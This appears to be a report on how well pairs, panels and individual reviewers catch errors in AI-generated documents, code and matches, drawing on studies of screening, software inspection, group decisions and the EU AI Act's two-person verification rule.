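A team can attend to more things at once than any one member can, but someone still has to combine what the members find. Klein (2006), in *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems*, credits teams with a wider range of expertise and the ability to work in parallel. But Klein also describes barriers that can make teams less alert, hide early signs of a problem and make the first information they receive harder to interpret. Teams are therefore not necessarily better than individuals at detecting problems.

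Splitting a document can create such barriers. Suppose a 40-page AI-written report gives a company's revenue as £18.2 million on page 6 and £12.8 million on page 31. Each figure looks reasonable in its own chapter. If one person reads the first half and another reads the second, neither sees both figures. The first reader may find £18.2 million surprisingly high but assume a later chapter explains it.

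If two reviewers each read half of a 40-page report, two figures on different pages chosen at random have a 51 percent chance (20/39) of falling in different halves. Splitting the report among four reviewers raises the chance that the figures fall in different parts to 77 percent. When figures that should agree are in different parts, no reviewer can find a mismatch between them by reading only their own part, however much time they have.

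The search model shows how much this matters. Assume again that each reviewer has one unit of time and separate blind spots for 20 percent of errors. Assume also that someone who reads both pages finds a mismatch as easily as any other error, and that looking for one kind of error takes half as long as looking for both.

| Arrangement | Misses among errors visible on one page | Misses among mismatches between pages |
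|---|---|---|
| Both check everything | 24% | 24% |
| Each checks half of the pages | 31% | 66% |
| One checks single pages, the other checks for mismatches | 31% | 31% |

If a fifth of the errors are mismatches, the overall miss rates are 24 percent for duplication, 38 percent for splitting and 31 percent for specialisation. Specialisation does better if each person checks for the kind of error they know best, and it leaves fewer errors than duplication once their blind spots for that kind fall below about 13 percent.

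These figures probably understate how many mismatches people would miss, even when they read the whole report. A reader who reaches page 31 has to remember a number from page 6, or at least remember that there was one. It would be safer for the readers to list every figure that appears more than once, with its page numbers, and for one person to compare the entries side by side. The list also makes it less risky to split the report when there isn't time for both readers to read all 40 pages. Each can check half and add its figures to a shared list, as long as someone has set aside time to check the completed list.

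## How separate judgments become one verdict

Once two reviewers have read a document, someone has to decide what happens if only one of them objects. Depending on that decision, the same two people can miss far fewer or far more errors than one reviewer would.

### Counting objections

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 documents, 20 of which contain an error. Each reviewer catches 70 percent of the faulty documents and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones, and the reviewers' judgments are independent. On average, four possible rules would give these results:

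| The firm holds back a document if | Errors missed, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Share of held documents that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| the only reviewer objects | 6 | 49 | 22% |
| either of two reviewers objects | 1.8 | 96 | 16% |
| both of two reviewers object | 10.2 | 2.5 | 80% |
| at least two of three reviewers object | 4.3 | 7 | 69% |

If each of two reviewers independently catches 70 percent of errors and either can stop a document, the firm catches 91 percent of errors and misses the 9 percent that both reviewers miss. If both have to object, the firm catches only the 49 percent that both see. With three such reviewers and a majority rule, it catches 78.4 percent, made up of the 34.3 percent that all three see and the 44.1 percent that exactly two see.

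Requiring two objections to block a document lets more errors through than having one reviewer. A firm could adopt this rule by accident, because "both reviewers must agree" can mean two opposite things. If a document needs two approvals before it goes out, either reviewer can block it, and the firm misses 1.8 errors. If it goes out unless both reviewers object, the firm misses 10.2.

Pairs distinguish faulty documents from sound ones about equally well under either rule. Sensitivity (d′) is 2.2 for one reviewer, 2.6 if either can object and 2.8 if both must. The rules differ mainly in the decision criterion, which also became more liberal when the pairs of friends judged flickering photographs together. A majority of three has a d′ of 3.2, but it misses 2.5 more errors than two reviewers who can each block a document. It also raises about 88 fewer false alarms, or 35 fewer for each extra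 error missed. Letting either reviewer object is the better choice for the expense report, where false alarms do little harm.

A majority vote among three reviewers needs the third only when the first two disagree. The first two disagree about 102 of the 1,000 documents, so a third who reads just those will produce the same verdicts with 2,102 readings instead of 3,000. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* describes the same approach in Australia's breast screening programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a third, highly experienced one settles their disagreements.

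Majority voting works poorly on errors that are hard to see, because it beats a single reviewer only on errors that each reviewer is more likely than not to catch. In the earlier example of 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, one reviewer misses 21 of the 100 errors, two reviewers miss 14.7 if one objection is enough, and three who vote miss 19.4. The three voters miss nearly 19 of the 20 hard errors, compared with 17 for one reviewer, because a reviewer who spots a hard error usually gets outvoted.

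### Looking again at disputed cases

A firm can treat an objection as a reason to look again, instead of acting on every objection or counting votes. Norway's breast screening programme does this on a large scale. Two radiologists independently score each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either score is 2 or higher, they discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, consulting a third radiologist if they can't agree.

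Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed screening results for 487,118 women. Radiologists discussed about 50,000 cases and recalled 19,780 women, 3,024 of whom were diagnosed with cancer. For 697 of the women with cancer, one of the two radiologists who read the mammogram had scored it as normal. A rule that recalled only women flagged by both radiologists would have missed those cancers, 23 percent of the total. Recalling every woman flagged by either radiologist would have led to two and a half times as many recalls.

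The radiologists discussed and dismissed 30,242 cases. In 117 of them, the woman was diagnosed with cancer within two years, before her next screening, and in another 277, that screening detected cancer. These women had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer between screenings compared with women both radiologists had originally cleared, so the dismissed doubts still carried some information. Some of the tumours may not have been visible at the time, so the figures don't show how many correct objections the radiologists gave up.

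### What two people can tell each other

A vote records which way each person leaned but not how strongly. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (*Optimally interacting minds*, 2010) tested whether pairs decide better when they tell each other how sure they are. Two people saw two brief displays, each containing six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained that patch, and if their choices differed, they talked until they agreed.

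The researchers measured sensitivity by how steeply a person's choices shifted towards the correct display as the contrast difference grew. They then compared the pairs with four models of what two people might share. If s₁ and s₂ are the members' sensitivities, the models predict that the pair's sensitivity will be at most:

- (s₁ + s₂)/2 if they share only their choices and in effect toss a coin when they disagree
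- the larger of s₁ and s₂ if they learn from feedback who is better and follow that person
- (s₁ + s₂)/√2 if they share how confident they are
- √(s₁² + s₂²) if they share what they saw and how reliable it is

The third formula follows from treating confidence as the strength of a person's evidence divided by the noise in their perception. When the pair add their confidence for and against each display, their signals add up to s₁ + s₂, but their independent noise, one unit each, adds up to only √2 units. Two equally good observers together therefore have a signal-to-noise ratio 41 percent higher than either one alone.

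When the stronger member has a sensitivity of 1, the pair beats that person only if (1 + s₂)/√2 is greater than 1, so the weaker member's sensitivity, s₂, must be above √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

| Weaker member's sensitivity | Pair tossing a coin | Pair sharing confidence | Pair sharing the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
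| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

A much weaker partner lowers the pair's accuracy because the pair gives equally confident judgments equal weight, and an unreliable observer can feel as sure as a reliable one on any given trial.

In the first experiment, 15 pairs with similar abilities were clearly more sensitive than their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to what one or both people saw. Pairs still gained when both members had the same amount of noise, but not reliably when only one had it. When the weaker member had less than 40 percent of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than the stronger member alone. The confidence model fitted these results, while the shared-evidence model predicted gains that did not occur.

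A third experiment tested whether people needed to communicate. The 14 new pairs saw each other's choices but couldn't exchange anything else. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to make the final decision. These pairs did not outperform their better members, although they learned the correct answer after every trial. In a fourth experiment, 11 pairs could talk but never learned the correct answers, and they again outperformed their better members.

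The 41 percent limit matters more for reviewers who have only an impression, such as that a summary is misleading, than for those who can point to an altered figure. Bahrami and colleagues tested people on faint patches in a laboratory, so the exact limit may not apply to documents.

### Combining answers without a conversation

The third experiment doesn't show that two people have to talk, because it prevented them from sharing their confidence in any other way. A firm could ask each reviewer to write down how sure they are.

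Jeckeln, O'Toole and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas compared discussing a judgment with averaging separate ones (Fontenot, 2018, *Study looks at collaboration, facial recognition*). Participants rated whether two photographs showed the same person, from 1 (sure it was the same person) to 5 (sure it was not). They judged half of the photographs alone and the other half with a partner, discussing their decision and giving a joint answer. The researchers also created pairs without discussion by averaging two people's separate ratings. Both kinds of pair were more accurate than individuals, and they performed almost identically.

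These results are compatible with those of Bahrami and colleagues, because a five-point rating includes confidence. If one person answers 1 and the other answers 4, the average is 2.5, which favours the person who was more confident. The pairs who could exchange only their choices had no way to give more weight to the more confident person.

Averaging ratings also makes it easy to add people, because they don't have to meet. In the Dallas study, averaging eight people's ratings brought accuracy close to perfect. O'Toole said that combining answers helps only if people "are doing a little bit different things", such as one looking at eyes and another at the shape of the face. If they all relied on the same information, the combined score would be no better than the best member's.

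Confidence may matter less in larger groups. Kramer and Javorková (2025), in *Face matching as a majority*, compared ways of combining answers in three face-matching tests and found that following the majority worked best. Weighting people's opinions brought no benefit. Two people who disagree have no majority, so a pair needs another way to decide. *Does interaction matter?* cites an earlier finding that always choosing the more confident person's answer can outperform both members of a pair, even if they never interact.

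Stated confidence is an imperfect guide, because people use the same words and numbers differently. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* cites many studies in which the same expression of confidence reflected very different levels of uncertainty. One reviewer who says "fairly sure" may be right nine times in ten, and another only six. The team might discover this difference by talking, or from a record of how often each reviewer's past objections were correct.

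Asking the same person twice is easier than finding a second reviewer, but it helps less. In Carragher and Hancock (2026), *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, participants took the same face-matching test three times, either in one session or over three weeks. Combining each person's own answers improved accuracy, and spacing out the attempts made no further difference. Combining different people's answers helped more. Kramer and Cartledge (2024), in *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces*, had people rate whether faces were real or AI-generated. Averaging different people's ratings improved detection, but averaging one person's two ratings helped little.

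In all of these tasks, people look at a particular picture and make one judgment about it. Reviewers of a long document must also find the passage to judge. If one reader rates a figure as probably wrong and the other never noticed it, there is no second rating to average. Treating the second reader's silence as confidence that the figure is correct would discard good objections.

### What inspection meetings find and lose

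Software inspections are closer to document review. Reviewers typically read a design, specification or piece of code on their own, then meet to go through it together. Supporters of these meetings have argued that discussion reveals faults nobody would find alone.

In 1993, the software researcher Lawrence Votta reported on 20 design inspections at AT&T. Only about 5 percent of the faults the teams found first came up at the meeting. In a later study of more than 100 code inspections at the same company, the average was 33 percent, ranging from zero at many meetings to as much as 80 percent at others.

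In *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, McCarthy, Porter and colleagues looked for reasons for this difference. Some developers searched for faults before the meeting, while others only familiarised themselves with the code and left the search for the meeting. A high share of faults found in meetings may therefore reflect how little people had searched beforehand. The researchers had notes on the discussions in 40 percent of the code inspections. Only 30 percent of the faults first found at those meetings arose from a visible group discussion. Reviewers may have found many of the others simply because they were looking at the code a second time.

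To test this idea, the researchers divided 21 graduate students into teams of three and gave each team two sessions per document. Teams whose members searched alone in both sessions found 46 percent of the known faults. Teams whose members searched alone and then met found 23 percent, and teams that used the first session only to prepare found 19 percent. The researchers considered these results preliminary because they covered just 13 inspections, but the results suggest that a firm should compare the value of an hour-long meeting with that of another hour of separate reading.

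Meetings can also lose faults that someone has already found. Porter and Votta measured this in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, among 48 students and the 18 professionals at Lucent Technologies whose reading methods the previous section described. Each person read for up to two hours and listed faults, and teams of three then met for up to two hours to compile a joint list.

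| Share of all known faults | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| First found at the meeting | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| Found by someone beforehand but missing from the team's list | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| Net effect of the meeting | −1.7 points | −3.3 points |

The net losses were not statistically significant, so the evidence doesn't show that meetings made the lists worse. But the teams spent up to six hours of working time on each meeting without finding more faults overall. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked some reviewers out of a correct finding, and that others may have forgotten a fault or could no longer reconstruct it. The meetings were held a day or two after the reading, whereas in practice the gap was often one or two weeks.

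Larger experiments found a clearer disadvantage to meetings. Bianchi, Lanubile and Visaggio (2001), in *A controlled experiment to assess the effectiveness of inspection meetings*, studied more than 100 students and found that merging people's separate lists captured more faults than holding a meeting. Most of the faults that teams lost had been on only one person's list. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance*, which covers 31 teams, also found that merged lists did better, for every class of fault. Teams were less likely to lose a fault if more members had found it beforehand. Teams that put more effort into their meetings found more new faults, so rushing a meeting may sacrifice its main benefit.

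*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) compared reviews with and without meetings in 24 groups of three. Meetings took significantly more effort and didn't find significantly more faults, but they removed more false alarms. Participants also preferred meetings, which could help a firm keep people engaged in reviewing but isn't evidence that they miss fewer faults.

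Most of these experiments used short technical specifications, and many of the participants were students. A meeting might contribute more when two specialists must combine what they know to find an error. McCarthy and colleagues looked for such errors in their small experiment but had too little data to identify any.

### When only one reviewer objects

Dismissing every objection that only one reviewer has raised can discard many of the errors that a team detects. In the example of 1,000 documents, exactly one of the two reviewers objects to about 102. These include about 8 documents with an error, nearly half of the 18 that the two reviewers detect between them. Dismissal often seems reasonable because it would be right for the other 92 percent.

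Disputed mammograms show the same pattern. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, reviewed 815 cases from one UK screening unit where the two readers disagreed. The unit recalled 312 of the women and found cancer in 40. Most of the objections were therefore false alarms, but ignoring them all would have left 40 cancers undetected at that screening.

A discussion helps only if it separates the good objections from the bad ones. Suppose the two reviewers of the 1,000 documents drop half of all objections that only one of them raised, regardless of merit. They then miss 6 errors (1.8 that neither caught and 4.2 that one caught but the pair dropped) and raise 49 false alarms, the same as one reviewer working alone. If they instead keep 90 percent of these objections that are correct and drop 70 percent of those that are mistaken, they miss 2.6 errors and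 raise about 30 false alarms.

A reviewer who correctly spots an error can still lose the argument for reasons unrelated to the error. The other reviewer may sound more certain after reading the passage and seeing nothing wrong, but not noticing a problem is weak evidence when people miss 30 percent of errors. The reviewer who objected may also have forgotten why a figure looked odd, or may not want to contradict a manager. If nobody wrote the objection down, the final report will look as though both reviewers thought the passage was correct.

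Writing down findings preserves objections that might be forgotten during discussion. Before seeing the other reviewer's list, each reviewer could record the page of every suspected error, what seems wrong, how sure they are and what evidence would settle the question. The firm can later compare these lists with the final one to see which objections the reviewers dropped and whether any were correct.

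Reviewers can then discuss only the points they disagree on, perhaps without meeting. *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Distributed Method for Code Inspection* (Scanniello, 2007) tested a web-based tool that merged reviewers' findings and highlighted conflicts. Students using it resolved most conflicts through written discussion, so they could often skip the meeting.

For the expense report, the firm could require evidence before anyone removes an item from the merged list. If one reader questions the £4,200 travel cost, the other would have to produce the receipt or the original report to remove it. When evidence can't settle a disagreement, such as whether a summary is misleading, the manager needs a default. Holding the document until someone revises the passage lets either reader block it, while releasing it means the problem goes out unless the objector can persuade a colleague who may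 have missed it.

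## What people miss in AI outputs, alone and in groups

Checking AI outputs can mean any of three tasks:

- Comparing an edit with its original. The analyst has the old expense report and looks for anything the AI system altered.
- Judging a fresh output. The AI system has written a report from scratch, so there is no earlier version to compare it with.
- Supervising an agent. An AI system carries out a job in several steps, such as writing and testing a program, and a person decides whether to step in or accept the result.

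The change-blindness experiments apply directly only to the first task. A person judging a fresh output may miss an error, but not because a change was hidden from them. Misses while supervising an agent are more like inattentional blindness, or like the errors of flight crews who failed to notice what their automated aid had missed.

### Comparing an edit with its original

Software that shows two versions side by side and marks the differences takes over most of the work that causes change blindness, because the analyst no longer has to remember £2,400 while looking at the new report. The analyst still has to judge whether each marked difference is a mistake. If the AI system has reworded every sentence, nearly the whole document will be marked, and the altered figure will be one difference among hundreds.

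A list of changes can also distract people who have other work to do. *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) tested such a list on 51 students who played a radar operator on a navy ship. The students classified aircraft by threat, judged how urgent each threat was, fired at hostile aircraft and watched for aircraft that turned hostile. For 25 of them, a table beside the radar logged every change. Each four-minute scenario contained 33 changes, but only eight mattered.

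Students with the table missed 14.9 percent of the important changes, and students without it missed 13.2 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. However, those with the table more often missed changes they had looked at. They also found the task more demanding and let hostile aircraft hit the ship more often. Vallières and colleagues conclude that the table worsened detection, but the total misses show only that it didn't help. Students spent only 2.4 percent of their time looking at the table.

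In a second experiment, 39 other students only had to report aircraft that turned hostile. This time the table clearly reduced misses, and students found changes faster and felt less pressure. They spent 11.5 percent of their time looking at the table.

For AI-edited documents, these results favour giving the list of differences to someone who has time to go through it. A firm could also sort the list so that altered numbers, names and dates come first. A second reader might be most useful if they only check that list. Having two people check it would add less. If marking the differences cuts one reader's miss rate from 30 to 5 percent, a second reader can lower it by at most another five points.

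### Judging a fresh output

In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) showed 59 people photographs and asked whether AI had modified each one. An AI system had replaced an object in most of them. In one photograph, for example, it replaced a dog with either a cat or a toaster. Viewers never saw the originals, so they had to judge each picture on its own, as they would a new AI output.

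Viewers missed the edit in 863 of 1,704 trials, or 51 percent. Someone guessing at random would miss about as many, so the figure alone doesn't show that viewers could tell edited pictures from untouched ones. But the odds of a correct answer were about twice as high for implausible objects, such as the toaster, as for plausible ones.

Webcam tracking showed that viewers looked at the edited area at least once in 1,381 trials. Viewers missed the edit in 863 trials, and they must have looked at the edited area in at least 540 of these, even if they missed every edit they never looked at. Webcam tracking is imprecise, but this suggests that viewers usually missed edits because they misjudged what they saw, not because they failed to look at it. Viewers looked at large edits for much longer than small ones, but an edit's plausibility made no measurable difference to where they looked.

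Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients also missed most of the errors that Biro and colleagues (2025) had planted in them. According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third. If two doctors each independently missed 70 percent of such errors, together they would still miss 49 percent.

Other reviewers have done much better. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from spoken consultations, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. A misheard word often looks out of place, and a doctor who was at the consultation knows roughly what the note should contain. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. The physicians in the messaging experiment missed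 so many errors of every kind that their miss rate for omissions did not stand out.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. An AI system gave some reviewers a recommendation on each legal requirement. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them. Reviewers without the AI system were less accurate than it was on every requirement, so those who used it gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its mistakes. These reviewers had a specific question to answer about each requirement, whereas a doctor reading a fluent message also has to think of the questions.

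### Supervising an agent

When an AI agent writes a program, it is hard for the reviewer to tell whether the code does what it should. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. For two tasks the code was correct, for two it failed an automatic check, and for two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. Participants were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. They could read, run and edit the code, and question the agent, before handing the work over.

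They handed over 43 of the 71 silent defects unrepaired, or 61 percent. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how each defect got through:

| What happened | Unrepaired defects |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic check | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
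| The participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't realise it | 5 |
| The participant noticed the defect but didn't repair it | 4 |

By this report's definition, the last four were not misses, which leaves a miss rate of 55 percent.

One task was to add up a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Asking the agent to "check" its code felt like verification, but participants who did this had not decided what might be wrong.

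Participants repaired 75 percent of the defects in the easiest task but 8 percent in the hardest. Two participants working separately would both fail to repair the easiest defect about 6 percent of the time, and the hardest about 85 percent. These figures are rough because only about a dozen people faced each defect, but such a wide range implies that people would miss many of the same defects.

Participants repaired 28 percent of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 percent in the second, after seeing which of their first three solutions had failed. Practice may explain part of the improvement. A warning from the automatic check seemed to have a shorter effect. People repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The latter group had just six people, so the result only weakly suggests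 that one good output can make a reviewer less careful.

### Do groups catch more of an AI system's mistakes?

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared 93 individuals with 92 groups. Participants read profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Everyone also saw the prediction of COMPAS, an algorithm American courts have used to assess this risk. COMPAS was right for only 57 percent of the defendants in the main task. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. The researchers aimed for groups of three, but 43 groups had two people.

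| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Wrong advice followed | 53% | 68% |
| Correct advice rejected | 37% | 24% |

The differences in following advice were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. If following wrong advice counts as a miss and rejecting correct advice as a false alarm, d′ was about 0.25 for both individuals and groups, so groups were no better at telling wrong advice from right. Groups needed more evidence before rejecting advice, whereas the pairs of friends who judged photographs became more willing to report a change.

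The groups may have behaved this way because of how they settled disagreements. The chat logs show some groups using the algorithm as a tiebreaker, with one member asking, "Should we go with the machine?" Suppose each member judged the cases as independently and as well as someone working alone, groups of three followed their majority, and pairs followed the algorithm whenever they disagreed. Groups would then follow wrong advice 65 percent of the time and reject correct advice 23 percent of the time, close to the observed 68 and 24 percent. Chiang and colleagues did not count how often groups broke ties this way, and other explanations could fit. But the calculation shows that a group can miss more than its members would alone without anyone becoming lazier or less perceptive.

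Letting either member of a pair reject the advice would have the opposite effect. Under the same assumptions, pairs would follow only 28 percent of wrong advice, but they would reject 60 percent of correct advice. When people can barely tell good advice from bad, changing the decision rule mostly reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to document review. Someone who spots the wrong travel cost can point it out and settle the matter, but no group member could do that with a mistaken prediction about reoffending, because reading a defendant's profile more carefully doesn't reveal the mistake. COMPAS also produces a risk score without a fluent explanation that might persuade a reader.

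No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given language-model outputs with known errors to individuals and to pairs or panels, and counted what each missed. The claim that teams miss fewer errors in such outputs therefore rests on the other kinds of evidence in this report, including studies of photographs, X-rays and software inspections.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could change their answers after consulting two AI systems. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams that had been wrong switched to it 82 percent of the time, compared with an average of 68 percent for correct advice. When both gave the same wrong answer, teams that had been right abandoned their own answer more than 10 percent of the time. When one system repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team rejected the other's correct advice 64.5 percent of the time. The teams treated agreement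 as evidence, which was usually sensible, but AI systems often share mistakes. The study didn't compare teams with people playing alone, so it doesn't show whether being on a team helped.

Natali et al. (2026) designed a study to compare groups that deliberate before seeing an AI system's advice with groups that see the advice first. The order could matter a great deal, because the groups that used COMPAS saw its prediction before any discussion.

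### Why reviewers of the same AI output may miss the same errors

Even if a firm hides two reviewers' findings from each other, the same AI output can influence both. They read the same confident sentences, the same explanation of how the AI system reached its answer and, in some products, the same stated confidence level. If the explanation makes a wrong figure look reasonable to one reviewer, it will probably do the same for the other.

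Explanations and richer displays don't necessarily help people catch mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) examined people who could accept or override AI advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. They overrode 43.8 percent of the wrong advice with one interface, but only 35.4 percent with a richer one. They also accepted more of the correct advice with the richer interface, 77.4 percent compared with 67.8 percent. Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice was low with both interfaces (d′ of roughly 0.3 to 0.4). The main difference was that people using the richer interface agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

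In an invented example, two reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors, independently, so together they miss 9 percent. The AI system then adds explanations, and for half of the errors the explanation is persuasive enough to raise each reviewer's miss rate to 60 percent. The pair now misses 9 percent of one half and 36 percent of the other, or 22.5 percent overall. Most of the increase comes from each reviewer missing more errors. If their misses were independent at their new average rate of 45 percent, the pair would miss about 20 percent, so their tendency to miss the same errors adds only about two points. A firm that measured reviewers' miss rates on documents without explanations could badly overestimate what two of them would catch in documents with persuasive ones.

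The errors that remain in better models' outputs may be harder to find, as in the document-editing study by Laban and colleagues. In the earlier example of 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, one reviewer missed 21 and two missed 14.7. If a new model made only eight of the easy errors but all of the hard ones, one reviewer would miss 17.4 and two would miss 14.5. The second reviewer would catch about three additional errors, down from about six, at the same cost to the firm. If the new model also made fewer hard errors, the second reviewer would catch even fewer, though fewer would get through.

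As errors become rarer, each reviewer may also miss a larger share of them because of the low-prevalence effect. Errors are still common in some AI products. Fox and colleagues also audited 565 medical consultation notes written by three commercial products and found at least one verified failure in 31 percent of the notes. But a note with one failure still consists mostly of correct statements, so someone checking it line by line will agree with nearly everything they read.

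### Reviewers with different knowledge or sources

Still, reviewers won't necessarily miss the same errors. Two people can react differently to the same fluent text if one of them knows something that contradicts it. Rhiannon Morgan caught the altered workplace photograph this way.

Programming skill helps to some extent. In the coding experiment, beginners repaired 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. A firm choosing a second reviewer for AI-written code should therefore prioritize programming skill over experience with agents.

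Expertise can give less protection when the AI system explains a wrong answer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI system gave a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and members of the public 75.5 percent. When it added only written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Tutors kept an advantage when the system highlighted the relevant passages, with or without written reasoning. In every case, people who saw wrong suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none.

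Expertise also doesn't help much if every expert looks for the same thing. Deng cites an experiment in which 83 percent of radiologists searching scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. A second radiologist with the same task would probably have missed it too.

Having group members who think differently may not be enough either. Chiang and colleagues measured how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge had influenced each participant's earlier predictions. Groups whose members differed more in these influences followed the algorithm less often but were no more accurate. Their members disagreed more but had no extra information about who would reoffend.

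Researchers can measure overlap more directly with AI reviewers by running several of them on the same planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), six review systems checked astrophysics papers, and the correlations between the errors they caught ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Two reviewers who each miss half of all errors would together miss 25 percent if their misses were independent, 30 percent at the lower correlation, and 38.5 percent at the higher one. The choice of partner can therefore matter even when every candidate has the same miss rate. A similar test with people would show whether a lawyer and an accountant overlap less than two accountants do.

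Giving reviewers different sources may be the more reliable approach, because it doesn't depend on finding people who think differently. Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues audited described a physical examination in their notes on a telephone consultation. This looks normal to anyone who has only the note, whatever their expertise, but someone who knows the consultation took place by phone can reject it immediately.

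When two people review an AI-written expense report, one could add up the travel receipts before seeing the report while the other reads it. The AI system's wording can't have influenced the first reader's total, and a mismatch with the report gives both readers something specific to investigate. Adding up the receipts repeats some of the work the firm wanted the AI system to do, so the firm could limit this check to the figures that would cause the most harm if they were wrong.

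## Two-person and panel review in law and practice

From December 2027, the European Union will require two people to confirm certain AI face and voice matches before anyone acts on them. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, by contrast, AI took over much of the second radiologist's work, and the programme found more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. An organisation can test whether a second reviewer would help with its own documents by planting known errors in them and counting how many get through.

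### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets out the two-person rule. Under the current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may act on an identification only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their face, voice or other features with a database. The European Commission says the rule applies if trouble breaks out at a football match and the stadium compares faces from its security cameras with a database. It says the rule doesn't apply to a camera at the entrance that looks for banned fans, because people actively step in front of it, or to unlocking a phone or logging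 in to a bank account.

Both people have to confirm a match, so either can block it. This should stop more wrong matches but also more correct ones. The rule can't correct cases where the system fails to recognise someone, because those cases never reach a reviewer.

Article 14 doesn't define "separately". Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, and says an automatic log of the two verifications could be enough. A single joint decision would break the rule on an ordinary reading, but neither passage forbids the second person from seeing the first one's answer. Two colleagues could apparently comply by pressing "confirm" one after the other, even though second inspectors in some experiments checked less when they could see a reliable partner's findings.

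The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Several of the Commission's examples of remote identification come from criminal investigations, such as identifying a burglary suspect from private security camera footage. The exemption could therefore exclude many of the cases where a wrong match would do the most harm.

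The start date has also moved. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amended *Article 113* sets 2 December 2027 for this group of high-risk systems. Under the amendments published by the Council of the European Union (2026), a system already in use by then comes under the rule only if its design later changes significantly. A private company that installs a system before that date and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

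### Would two people catch a wrong match?

People are bad at matching unfamiliar faces. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one face* puts the average person's error rate at 10 to 30 percent, depending on the test. Individual accuracy ranges from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect.

Professional experience doesn't guarantee skill at matching faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14 percent of the "fraudulent" photographs, and in a second comparison they did no better than students. An organisation that needs competent verifiers should therefore test them on face pairs whose correct answers are known.

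Suppose two officers each accept 14 percent of wrong matches and reject 10 percent of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 2 percent of wrong matches get past both officers, but 19 percent of correct matches get at least one rejection. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.31, the highest figure that seemed likely for the friends who judged flickering photographs, nearly 6 percent of wrong matches get past both.

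In the first experiment in Dowsett and Burton's *Unfamiliar Face Matching* (2015), 60 students decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Pairs who discussed each decision were more accurate than people who worked alone. People who gave their answers to an experimenter in the room did no better than those who worked alone, so having someone else present doesn't seem to explain the pairs' advantage.

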